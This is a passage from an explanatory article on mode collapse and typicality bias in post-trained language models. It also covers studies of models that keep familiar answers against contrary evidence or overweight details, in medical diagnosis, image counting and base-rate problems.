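Suppose the usual answer is right for 90% of the people who ask a question and a rarer answer is right for the other 10%. A user then mentions a detail that is 15 times as common among people for whom the rarer answer is right. The prior odds of 1 to 9 become 15 to 9, so the rarer answer now has a probability of 62.5% and is the better guess. With a $\gamma$ of 2, sharpening could affect this in two ways:

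| What the model uses | Calculation (odds of the rarer answer) | Probability of the rarer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct posterior | (1/9) × 15 | 62.5% |
| Sharpened posterior | ((1/9) × 15)² | 74% |
| Sharpened prior, then the detail | (1/9)² × 15 | 16% |

Only the last of these would make the model ignore the detail. Zhang and colleagues' formula describes the middle row, because it sharpens $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, and $x$ is the whole prompt, including the detail. If the two answers earn the same true reward, sharpening can't change which is more probable, because raising two numbers to the same positive power never reverses their order. A base model that uses the detail correctly would become too confident in the rarer answer, which is the opposite of ignoring the detail. With a weaker detail whose ratio is 5, the rarer answer should have a probability of 36%, but sharpening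 would lower it to 24%.

The situation changes if the base model hasn't made enough use of the detail and the reward has to correct it. For the less typical answer to become the more probable one after training, its advantage in true reward must exceed

$$(\alpha + \beta)\,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(\text{typical answer} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(\text{atypical answer} \mid x)}.$$

Without typicality bias, $\alpha$ is zero and only $\beta$ multiplies the logarithm. The bias therefore multiplies the required advantage by $\gamma$.

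Suppose the base model still gives the usual answer a probability of 90% after reading the detail, perhaps because it has seen few cases like this one. Suppose the rarer answer is better by 0.3 units of reward and $\beta$ is 0.1. Without bias, the required advantage is 0.22, and training raises the rarer answer's probability from 10% to 69%. If $\alpha$ is also 0.1, the required advantage is 0.44 and the rarer answer reaches only 20%, so most users with the detail get the wrong advice even though the reward favors the right answer. Typicality bias can therefore preserve a base model's failure to use a detail, though it doesn't create that failure.

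The last row of the table could also arise if raters reward answers that are familiar in general, not just as replies to that prompt. A rater skimming many medical answers might like "rest and drink plenty of fluids" because it sounds like good advice, without noticing that this patient has just returned from Limpopo. The bonus would then depend on how common the answer is across all prompts. With $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$, multiplying the posterior odds of 15 to 9 by the prior odds of 1 to 9 gives the 16% in the table. This is a guess about raters, and the HelpSteer test can't confirm or exclude it because that test measured how typical each answer was given its prompt. If the guess is right, careless raters would do more harm on unusual prompts than on ordinary ones, which researchers could check by having experts and ordinary raters judge the same answers.

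### Narrow examples

Typicality bias acts through ratings, but a model can lose much of its variety before training uses any ratings. Post-training often starts with example answers, then uses preferences between pairs of answers, and ends with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and receives rewards.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how each post-training stage changed the diversity of answers from Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers published the intermediate versions. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

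| Version of Olmo 3 | Example answers | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think version's loss of variety happened while it was learning to imitate examples. The examples came from just two other models, so it probably learned their habits. The Instruct version started from the Think model as it was after that first stage, then trained on examples from a wider range of sources. It typically regained about 40% of the lost variety, then lost much of it again during preference training.

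The first stage used no ratings, so ratings can't have directly caused the losses there. They could have contributed indirectly, since the models that wrote the examples had been through post-training. But preferences account for only about a third of the loss in the Instruct version and very little in the Think version, so typicality bias can't be the main direct cause, at least for this family. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the examples, because the two versions' training differed in several ways.

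Some of the lost variety wasn't worth keeping, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the decline in variety remained on a set of programming problems, and 83% remained on a test of following instructions. In fiction, the RL-Zero version kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but a judge model rated its stories no better than the base model's. The same judge chose the other two versions' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

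Measures of vocabulary can miss this narrowing. The Think version's stories used a wider range of words and phrases than the base model's, but were much more alike in meaning. Readers may not notice the repetition from the wording of any one story.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, also attribute the loss of variety to training examples that cover a narrow range of subjects. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but the reverse was true after post-training. Training on more examples reduced variety further. Springer and colleagues think larger models fit the examples more closely, and so also pick up that narrow range.

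### The training objective and the sampling settings

The reinforcement learning objective can also produce mode collapse even when raters are unbiased. When the penalty for leaving the base model is weak, a small difference in reward can make one answer nearly certain, as the travel-question example in the first section showed. When rewards are equal, the formula preserves the base model's uneven spread. If three correct answers start at 60%, 30% and 10% and earn the same reward, they stay at those percentages, so the rarest answer stays rare even though it is as good as the others.

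GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that a lack of variety is the natural result of correctly optimizing reward with a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of distance from the base model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related argument that, without the penalty, maximizing the average reward pushes a model toward a few outcomes even when many are about equally good, and that the penalty only works against this tendency.

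The Olmo 3 models show that the amount of narrowing depends on how a model is trained. The RL-Zero version kept 93% of its variety on average after reinforcement learning. But on a set of grade-school math problems, the Instruct version lost 37% of the base model's variety during reinforcement learning, probably because the training rewarded one dominant way of solving them. The training objective explains why outputs tend to narrow, but not how far a particular model has moved toward the theoretical optimum.

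Language models generate text by sampling, which means selecting each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Users and developers can often flatten these probabilities by raising a setting called temperature. If the model made a single choice among whole answers, a temperature of 2 would exactly undo a $\gamma$ of 2. It takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to total 100%, so the jokes at 78%, 20% and 2% would go back to about 60%, 30% and 10%.

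Models generate text one token at a time, and many of the less probable tokens lead to nonsense. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested 14 models and found good and bad tokens mixed together far down the rankings, so a high temperature lets in both. Cutting off the less probable tokens keeps out the bad ones but also removes many good answers, and these losses compound. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the good continuations at each of ten important steps, only about 11% of the good answers remain possible. Sampling settings can reduce or worsen mode collapse, but the main problem is in the probabilities the model assigns.

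### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke about coffee. The idea is that a collapsed model still gives the most typical reply, but when the request is for several jokes, that reply is a range of jokes instead of one particular joke. The user or a program can then pick one. Asking for answers with probabilities below, say, 1% makes the results even more unusual.

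In tests on poems, stories and jokes, this produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from asking for one at a time. Larger models benefited more. The method takes more computation than generating a single answer, and writing quality fell somewhat with smaller models.

Much of the gain comes from asking for several answers, with or without probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average diversity scores were:

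| Task | One answer at a time | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Human raters also saw more variety with probabilities than without, though for jokes the difference was small. A model can avoid repeating its earlier answers when they are in the same conversation, but not when they are in separate ones.

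Later studies found no advantage in asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or worse. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, found that a plain list often beat verbalized sampling and every other earlier method they tried. They suggest this is partly because they tuned the length of the list and collected up to 512 answers per prompt, far more than earlier studies. Most users can therefore reasonably start with "give me ten different ideas" and treat the probabilities as optional.

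The success of a plain list also weakens one argument for the typicality account. Verbalized sampling works roughly as Zhang and colleagues predicted, but this is little evidence that typicality caused the collapse, because a list would help a collapsed model whatever the cause.

### Letting dice make the choices

A list runs out of good ideas eventually, and separate lists tend to repeat each other. Geng and colleagues get around this by taking the random choices away from the model:

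1. The model names the decisions that will shape the answer, such as a story's setting and main character.
2. For the first decision, it lists several options, and an ordinary random number generator picks one.
3. It does the same for each later decision, taking the earlier picks into account. A story set in ancient Rome might get a list of characters that includes gladiators.
4. The model writes an answer that fits all the picks.

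With Claude Opus 4.8, about 55 answers produced this way were as varied as 256 from plain lists. The comparison counted only answers whose quality was at least 95% of the model's usual average for the prompt, so nonsense couldn't raise the score. When the model, rather than dice, made the "random" choices, variety in open-ended chat fell by about half, because the model kept picking options near the middle of its lists.

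This method also worked better with models that followed instructions better, even though those models' ordinary answers tended to be less varied. A model can therefore be able to produce many good answers and still give only one by default. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that developers can't solve the problem at the prompting stage alone, but they had only tried turning off the model's step-by-step reasoning, a much weaker intervention.

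Banning a model's usual answers is less effective than keeping track of its earlier answers and avoiding the frequent ones. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examined character names in 44,782 stories by 20 models. Banning overused names like Elara and Elias led the models to overuse other names, many of which weren't real names. In the more successful method, the model proposed several sets of names with probabilities, and a program chose among them, avoiding names that had appeared often in earlier stories. The chance that two characters had the same name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. This method is available to a company that generates thousands of stories, but not to a chatbot that handles each conversation separately, because it requires counting names across stories.

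### Changing the training

Developers can instead try to keep the variety from disappearing. The most suitable method depends on which cause they think matters most.

If the examples are too narrow, developers can use broader ones or limit what the model learns from the narrow ones. Springer and colleagues limit what the model learns by attaching a short description of the subject matter to each document in the first stage of training. During post-training, the model then learns how to write an answer that fits a description, but not which descriptions to choose, so its range of subjects stays close to the original. In the best case, models trained this way lost one sixth as much variety as models trained in the usual way. But developers have to plan for this method before they train the base model.

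If the training objective causes the narrowing, developers can change how it treats rare answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each answer's reward by its current probability, so that rare good answers receive larger rewards. The ideal model then gives each answer a probability proportional to its reward. Two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would have probabilities of about 53% and 47%, instead of one answer dominating. GX-Chen and colleagues rescale rewards with a similar aim. These methods still require accurate rewards, because if raters undervalue unusual answers, the model will continue to give them too rarely.

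Developers can also change a finished model to make its answers more varied. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of a model's layers to their state before post-training. On open-ended questions, this increased variety while keeping most answers correct, and combining it with verbalized sampling helped further. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to respond to special markers that each call for a different kind of answer.

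The most direct response to Zhang and colleagues' account would be to correct the raters' bias. In principle, a developer could do this by estimating $\alpha$ and subtracting the typicality bonus from the reward. But if raters sometimes score typical answers higher because those answers are clearer, subtracting the whole bonus would teach the model to write less clearly. The uncertainty about what the HelpSteer estimates measure therefore makes this correction risky.

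### When to give one answer and when to give a spread

Variety lowers accuracy when a question has one right answer and the model has to commit to one. The model should then always give the most probable answer. In the earlier example, the rarer answer had a probability of 62.5%. A model that always gives it is right 62.5% of the time, while one that gives each answer as often as it is likely to be right is correct only 0.625² + 0.375², or 53%, of the time. If some mistakes do more harm than others, the model should always give the answer with the best expected result instead. For example, if 1,000 travelers report a fever after a week in Limpopo, all 1,000 should hear that they need a malaria test.

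A model can always give the same answer and still report a 62.5% chance that it is right. Another reason to worry about sharpening is that a model that has turned 62.5% into 74% may give the right answer but mislead users about how certain it is.

When many answers are good, as with jokes or story ideas, the model should vary its answers widely. How often it gives each answer need not match how common that answer is in the base model or in human writing. A joke that only one comedian in a thousand would think of may be worth telling more than one time in a thousand. The main limit is quality, because a user who wants an original story still wants a good one.

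Simulated populations need a different kind of spread, one that matches the real population. If half of heart failure patients are women, about half of the simulated patients should be too. Always describing the most common patient would be wrong, and so would giving every age from 1 to 100 an equal share. A class that learned from GPT-4's mostly male simulated patients might be slower to suspect heart failure in a woman. A teacher may have good reasons to include extra rare cases, but should then tell students that the mix isn't realistic.

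*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) checks simulated populations by comparing how often two independent answers to the same question agree, for a model and for people. If people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, two of them agree half the time. If a model answers yes 90% of the time, two of its answers agree 82% of the time, or 1.64 times as often. On social surveys, three of four small models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before further training, so their answers were too uniform. On programming tasks, some models were too uniform and others too varied. With enough training on real human answers, the ratios moved toward 1 in both cases.

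This check can't detect every error. A model that said no 90% of the time when 90% of people say yes would have a perfect ratio of 1. One should therefore also compare each answer's share with its real share, within subgroups where possible. If nobody has surveyed a population, there may be no reliable figures for comparison. Verbalized sampling can help in such cases, but only to the extent that the model represents the population accurately. In a simulation of charitable giving, it brought donations closer to what real people gave, but the simulated donors still wrote in a more complex style than real ones.

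Many requests need both approaches. Suppose a user wants a bedtime story for a child who is afraid of dogs. The plot, setting and hero's name can vary freely, and the next parent should get a different story, but no version should include a frightening dog. A model or program that adds variety should therefore first identify what the user has fixed, then vary only the rest.

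## Models that keep the typical answer against the evidence

Typicality bias can preserve a base model's failure to use a detail, but the formulas don't show how often finished models fail this way. Researchers measure this rate by changing one detail of a case so that the right answer changes, then checking whether the model's answer changes too. Psychologists call the human version of this failure the Einstellung effect. A familiar problem brings a familiar solution to mind, which keeps people from noticing that the solution no longer fits.

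### One changed line in a medical history

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen, and has a relative who once had a collapsed lung. In the original case, the patient has also had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another one. The edited case replaces the patient's earlier collapsed lung with a past blood clot in a deep vein, and the correct diagnosis becomes a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has traveled to the lungs. Everything else stays the same, including the relative's history.

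The researchers made the pairs in four steps:

1. They took computer-generated patients from a public data set called DDXPlus. They kept only those for whom the data set gave the correct diagnosis and its closest rival almost the same probability, within half a percentage point.
2. They converted each record into a first-person description.
3. A language model found the phrase that most favored the correct diagnosis over the rival, and replaced it with one that favored the rival.
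4. Three language models judged whether the edited case supported the new diagnosis. The pair stayed in the test if at least two said yes.

The main measure is how often a model gives the old diagnosis for the edited case, counting only pairs whose original case it solved. One can also calculate from the published scores how often the model switched to the new diagnosis and how often it gave neither. The table's last three columns are shares of the pairs whose original case the model solved.

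| Model | Originals solved | Kept the old diagnosis | Switched correctly | Gave neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Lingshu-7B (a small medical model) | 15% | 37% | 21% | 42% |

GPT-5 therefore followed the edit in only about 29% of the pairs where it had solved the original. Claude kept the old diagnosis less often than GPT-5, but it was no better at finding the new one and more often gave some other diagnosis.

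Chen and colleagues sorted the errors of three models into types, mainly using GPT-5, and had human experts check a sample. In just over 35% of GPT-5's own errors, its written reasoning never mentioned the changed detail. In 43%, it mentioned the detail but didn't weigh it properly against the usual diagnosis. In 22%, it explained the detail away, sometimes by inventing a medical mechanism to make it fit the usual diagnosis. These types may need different remedies. A reminder to read carefully might help with the first type, but it seems less likely to help with the third, where the reasoning already addresses the detail.

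### What the pairs measure

The test includes only cases in which the two diagnoses were, according to the data set, about equally probable even before the edit, so it reveals little about how models use base rates. Base rates gave the models no reason to prefer the old diagnosis after the edit. It looks more like the models that kept it stayed with the first pattern that the unchanged details suggest.

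The near ties also help explain why GPT-5 solved only 54% of the originals, and they probably inflate the main measure. When two diagnoses are almost tied, a model solves the original if it happens to favor the one marked correct. The test counts only pairs whose original the model solved, so it selects cases in which the model already favored the old diagnosis.

Some edited cases are also debatable. A young smoker with sudden chest pain and a family history of collapsed lungs could well have a collapsed lung, even with a past blood clot. A careful doctor would consider both diagnoses and order urgent imaging, but the test accepts only one answer. The model judges, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, were also among the models tested. They were given the intended diagnosis and asked only whether the evidence made it "plausible and likely", which could also be true of the original diagnosis.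 Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96%, but they did not take the test themselves, so there is no human score for comparison.

These flaws make the exact percentages hard to interpret, but they probably don't explain the whole result. Each edit removes a detail that favors the old diagnosis and adds one that favors the new. Since the two diagnoses started nearly tied, the new one should have come out well ahead, yet GPT-5 gave the old one nearly twice as often.

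### Five-legged pumas

Counting is a cleaner test because the number of legs on a pictured animal is hard to dispute. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five vision language models, which answer questions about images, on altered pictures of familiar things. These included pumas with five legs, birds with three, Adidas shoes with four stripes, flags with an extra star and chessboards with an extra row.

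All five models answered every question about the ordinary versions correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the familiar count or fact. One of the seven tasks inflates that average because it used yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, half of them unaltered, and guessing would get half the questions right. Accuracy on the other six tasks averaged about 11%, including 2% on animal legs.

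A strong prior doesn't justify these answers. Nearly every puma has four legs, so a blurry glimpse of a fifth shouldn't convince anyone, but a clear picture is much stronger evidence. People who saw the animals for two seconds counted the legs almost perfectly.

The models may have detected the extra leg without using it. Vo and colleagues examined LLaVA-OneVision, a small model in which one part processes the image and another produces the answer. A simple classifier trained on the image part's output distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of the time, but the full model was right only 50% of the time because it almost always answered "four". A classifier trained on the model's last layer still reached 89%, so most of the information got that far without affecting the answer. However, the full model was also right only 66% of the time when distinguishing four plain rectangles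 from five, so some of its trouble was with counting in general.

Much of the models' tendency to give the familiar answer came from what surrounded the subject. Removing or simplifying the background raised accuracy to 38% and lowered the share of familiar answers to 35%. Printing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture lowered accuracy to about 13%.

On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined, while the share of familiar answers kept falling. The models set the length of their own reasoning and may have reasoned longest about the pictures that were hardest for them, so the decline doesn't prove that extra reasoning lowered accuracy. One model, o3, did no reasoning on 36% of the questions.

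GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues added later, scored 31%. Most of its improvement came from counting chess pieces, where it scored 85%, but it still scored only 5% on counting animal legs. Grok 4 scored 18%. Both models date from 2025 and are several generations old, so these scores don't measure what current models can do.

### When a fact makes the usual answer impossible

The changed detail in the medical pairs has to be weighed against other evidence, but a broken-leg cue decides the answer by itself. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar medical cue suggests the usual response but a fact or circumstance rules it out. For example, a patient takes a blood thinner, which suggests a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. GPT-4o still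 answered that a bleed was possible in a patient without a brain, citing an abnormal recording of brain waves. On a question about a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, o1 made the false claim that special cuffs exist for measuring blood pressure on the forehead.

Five doctors averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. Most of the models dated from 2024. They were also overconfident, in that they often gave the same wrong answer each time a question was repeated.

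The doctors' score is low for questions meant to require only a new medical graduate's knowledge. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the doctors chose an answer that the researchers had marked wrong. Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would make a model answer inconsistently, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was usually consistent on these 20, whether right or wrong. But a wrong answer key could also make a good model look consistently wrong. DeepSeek-R1 and most of the doctors both clearly missed eight questions. The researchers inspected these eight and found no systematic flaws, but an independent check would be more convincing.

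Associations between words may contribute to such errors. Blood thinners and brain bleeds often appear in the same texts, and that association remains even if a patient has no brain. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested how far base models rely on such associations. They compared the probabilities each model gave to pairs of sentences, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and the same sentence ending in "brake". An explorer is unlikely to give a car a parking ticket but could, whereas a brake can't, even though "brake" is more closely related to cars.

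In pairs like this one, none of the models did better than chance, and on average they favored the impossible sentence more than half the time. They did better when the possible sentence was also typical, or when the impossible word was unrelated to the subject. In one family of models, examined at different sizes and stages of training, performance on the other comparisons generally improved with training, but performance on pairs like this one never rose above chance.

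The study shows that a base model may give a related but impossible continuation more probability than a possible but unusual one, which post-training then has to correct. A sentence's probability reflects how people write as well as what can happen, so these results don't show how a chatbot would answer a direct question. A finished assistant would very likely say no if someone asked it whether a brake can write a parking ticket. The models also favored common words, and the test covered only older base models, with 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin ones.

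### Are stronger models more susceptible?

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more likely to keep a typical diagnosis that no longer fits, because they have learned what is usual so well that they filter out evidence against it. Among the general models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most original cases, and both kept the old diagnosis more than half the time when the cases were altered.

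The other columns of the table suggest a simpler explanation, which is that a weak model can avoid keeping the old diagnosis by giving scattered answers. Lingshu-7B kept the old diagnosis least often of the four models, but it was worse than GPT-5 at finding the new one. All the general models in the study except Gemini switched correctly in 26% to 29% of the pairs whose original case they had solved, and GPT-5 was at the top of that range. GPT-5 also got both cases right in 15.8% of all pairs, more than any other model working without extra software. Within the Qwen3 family, the smallest model kept the old diagnosis 54% of the time and the two larger ones 43%.

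Kim and colleagues also found that larger models generally did better within the Claude, Gemini and OpenAI families. The best evidence for the opposite view comes from images, on which Vo and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from each of two open families. The larger models gave the familiar answer more often, 72% against 59% in one family and 68% against 53% in the other. Their accuracy was little better in one family and slightly worse in the other. Greater knowledge may therefore make a model more likely to give the usual answer when it is still poor at reading the evidence. But GPT-5 did much better on the images than the earlier general models, so this tendency doesn't simply rise with ability.

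### Leaving the weighing to a separate program

If language models weigh details badly, developers can have a separate program do the weighing. Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MOBAYES*, describe a system in which a language model handles only the conversation. A separate program holds a table of how common each disease is and how often each symptom occurs with it. The program selects the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most. The language model asks the patient that question and converts the reply into a value the program can use, such as "yes, but unsure". The program updates every disease's probability by Bayes' rule. It gives a diagnosis once one disease is probable enough, or declines to give one if no disease reaches that point by the end.

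In a test with 50 simulated patients from DDXPlus, MoBayes with the small model GPT-5.4 nano was right 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the much larger GPT-5.4 working alone. Only 13 of the patients had rare diseases, and MoBayes diagnosed nine of them correctly (69%), while GPT-5.4 diagnosed seven (54%). GPT-5.4 did almost the same on common diseases (55%), although the paper describes it as degrading sharply on rare ones. MoBayes had its largest advantage on common diseases, where it was right 90% of the time. MoBayes also had a table built from about a million records in the same data set, which GPT-5.4 lacked.

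In another experiment, which removes that advantage, GPT-5.4 filled in the table from its own medical knowledge and separately supplied the symptom rates for the simulated patients. On a 100-point scale that combines accuracy with willingness to give a diagnosis, GPT-5.4 working alone scored 95 on common diseases but 75 on rare ones. MoBayes scored 83 and 84. GPT-5.4 could apparently produce a useful table for the rare diseases, but it made less use of the same knowledge in conversation. The comparison still favors MoBayes in one respect, because the researchers generated each symptom independently of the others. That independence is an assumption built into MoBayes, but real symptoms are often correlated.

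When Kesmen and colleagues ignored base rates by giving every disease the same prior, MoBayes's overall accuracy stayed at 70%. It correctly diagnosed two more of the 13 patients with rare diseases, but two fewer of the 17 with moderately common ones. In a clinic where rare diseases make up far less than a quarter of cases, equal priors would probably do more harm than good. Priors that depended on the patient's age and sex raised accuracy to 74%, though that is a difference of only two patients out of 50.

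A serious weakness of MoBayes is that it can't use details users volunteer outside the question it has just asked. If the feverish traveler mentioned Limpopo while answering a question about headaches, the program wouldn't use that detail. It also can't diagnose a disease that isn't in its table, and it still depends on accurate reports of the conversation. In about half of the wrong diagnoses across six versions of the system, the program had received several false reports of symptoms.

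### Which remedies have measured support

Chen and colleagues' own remedy leaves the diagnosis to the language model but makes it check the evidence in stages first. The model lists five possible diagnoses and, separately, the patient's findings, marking each finding as present, absent or not mentioned. It then searches medical databases for findings that distinguish the diagnoses, notes which expected findings are missing, and chooses a diagnosis. With Qwen3-32B, the check reduced the share of old diagnoses from 43.5% to 38.3%. Adding stored reasoning from a set of 853 training cases reduced it further, to 33.8%.

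The stored cases mainly raised the model's accuracy on the original cases, from 55% to 69%. They didn't help it find the new diagnosis. In pairs where the model solved the original case, it switched correctly 29% of the time without the check or the stored cases, 36% with the check alone, and 35% with both.

The table compares this check with the remedies that Vo and colleagues tried on altered images.

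| Remedy | What the scores measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the evidence in stages | Correct switches, Qwen3-32B | 29% | 36% |
| Tell the model to rely only on the image | Altered images, five models | 17% | 19% |
| Ask it to double-check | Altered images, five models | 17% | 20% |
| Remove the background | Altered images, five models | 17% | 38% |
| Offer tools for zooming and cropping | Altered images, o4-mini | 23% | 25% |
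| Show examples and hint that the number of legs is unusual | Animal legs, GPT-4.1 | 10% | 61% |
| Mark each leg's position before counting | Animal legs, Molmo-72B | 49% | 90% |

General advice to be careful barely helped. Methods that direct a model's attention to the relevant evidence did better when the model used them. o4-mini used its tools on only 30% of the questions, but got 52% of those right. Molmo-72B, which is trained to point at objects in an image, scored 90% on the questions where it pointed. Both models may have used these methods on easier questions, so the gains could be smaller if developers required them every time. Still, Moondream, a tiny model whose counting function always marks positions, scored 74% on animal legs, far higher than any of the large general models.

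The hint's score overstates its usefulness, because the hint gives away that the usual answer is wrong. It also worked much less well with o4-mini. With examples and the hint, that model's share of usual answers on animal legs fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only to 8%, so it avoided the usual answer but usually still miscounted the legs. Vo and colleagues tested the hint only on altered pictures, and a model that received it with every picture might start reporting extra legs on ordinary pumas.

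The staged check has better support in this respect because Chen and colleagues also measured it on the unedited cases, where the typical pattern was right. Accuracy on those cases rose from 40% to 55% with the check, but fell to about 30% when several copies of the same model discussed each case.

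## Models that give personal details too much weight

The opposite error is to abandon a good default because of a weak detail, as when a model recommends a malaria test for the traveler from Cape Town. Researchers have looked for this error in problems where a test result or a stray fact can outweigh the base rate, and in assistants that remember facts about their users and bring them up where they don't belong.

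### Estimating disease before and after a test

*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with 553 clinicians on five cases. Four described realistic patients, and the fifth was a textbook problem with the same answer as the Harvard question, 2%. The researchers gave GPT-4 each case 100 times. The table shows the median estimates.

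| Case | Before the test: correct | GPT-4 | Clinicians | After a positive result: correct | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 72% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 1–4% | 3% | 10% | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 26% | 20% | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |
| Textbook problem | – | – | – | 2% | 2% | 95% |

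GPT-4 solved the textbook problem, which most clinicians got badly wrong. But in the heart case, its estimate rose from a sound 3% to 69% after a positive result. The correct figures imply a likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 for a positive result, while GPT-4's medians imply about 72 and the clinicians' about 21. Both GPT-4 and the clinicians may have answered with roughly the test's accuracy, as people answer with the witness's accuracy in the cab problem.

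The other cases went wrong in different ways. For breast cancer, GPT-4's initial estimate was about four times too high and it then adjusted the estimate too little, so the two errors roughly canceled out. In the urinary case, the question described an infection, but the patient only had harmless bacteria in the urine. GPT-4 missed this, though some clinicians noticed it. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, the survey that supplied the clinicians' answers, attributes most of their overestimates to the figures they gave before any test.

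GPT-4 is long out of date, so its scores matter less now than the contrast between the heart case and the textbook problem. A model can apply Bayes' rule correctly when a problem gives the numbers and still greatly overestimate the strength of a piece of evidence when it has to come up with the numbers itself, which is usually the case because users rarely provide them.

### Are the classic problems a fair test?

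In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave classic psychology questions to models that four companies had released by 2024. Larger and newer models did better on the ten questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor helped a little.

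However, these scores are weak evidence of how well models use base rates. The question that Bini and colleagues label "base-rate neglect" is the Linda problem, in which people read about an outspoken woman who cares about social justice. Many then judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A model can answer correctly without knowing how common either group is, so a correct answer doesn't show that it can weigh a base rate against a description.

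Many books and web pages also include famous problems with their solutions, so a model may have memorized the answers. A simple check is to change the numbers. If the city in the cab problem has equal numbers of Green and Blue cabs, the correct answer is 80%, and a model that still gives 41% is repeating a memorized answer.

Vitali and Banaji found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave answers close to those from Bayes' rule on the less familiar doctor-and-nurse problem, but Claude was always 100% certain when it estimated the likelihoods first.

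*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of new questions and compared each model's answers with and without a feature meant to mislead it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average answer moved by 2.7 points for Qwen2.5 72B, 4.3 for GPT-4o mini and 7.7 for Llama 3.3 70B. But these averages combine base-rate questions with questions about other errors, such as sticking with a failing project because of the money already spent. Prompts meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy on this group of questions by 4.4%.

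A general warning about bias can't replace an explanation of which information deserves more weight. For example, one prompt in the later experiments warned models that earlier examples of similar situations "do not reliably predict future performance". A base rate summarizes exactly those examples, so a model that followed this warning would neglect base rates more.

### Irrelevant details in medical questions

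Details irrelevant to a diagnosis should not change it. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) introduces MedDistractQA, which tests this by adding irrelevant information to medical exam questions. It also cites earlier research in which changing the order of a patient's details reduced diagnostic accuracy by up to 18%. In another test, irrelevant sentences reduced models' accuracy on grade-school math problems by up to 35%.

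The math result is easier to interpret, since an unrelated sentence can't change a sum. In medicine, it is harder to be sure that a detail is irrelevant. *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added supposedly irrelevant details to ten cases without changing the symptoms, history or test results. In one example, the patient believes that high cholesterol is a modern myth. Someone who believes this may have refused treatment for years, which would make heart disease more likely. The researchers' list of irrelevant details also includes "family history", which doctors often use in diagnosis.

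It is therefore reasonable for a model to slightly raise its estimate of the chance that this patient has a heart problem, but dropping a diagnosis that the test results clearly support would be a mistake. A fair test must either add only details with a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1 or count only changes too large for the added detail to justify.

### Assistants that remember their users

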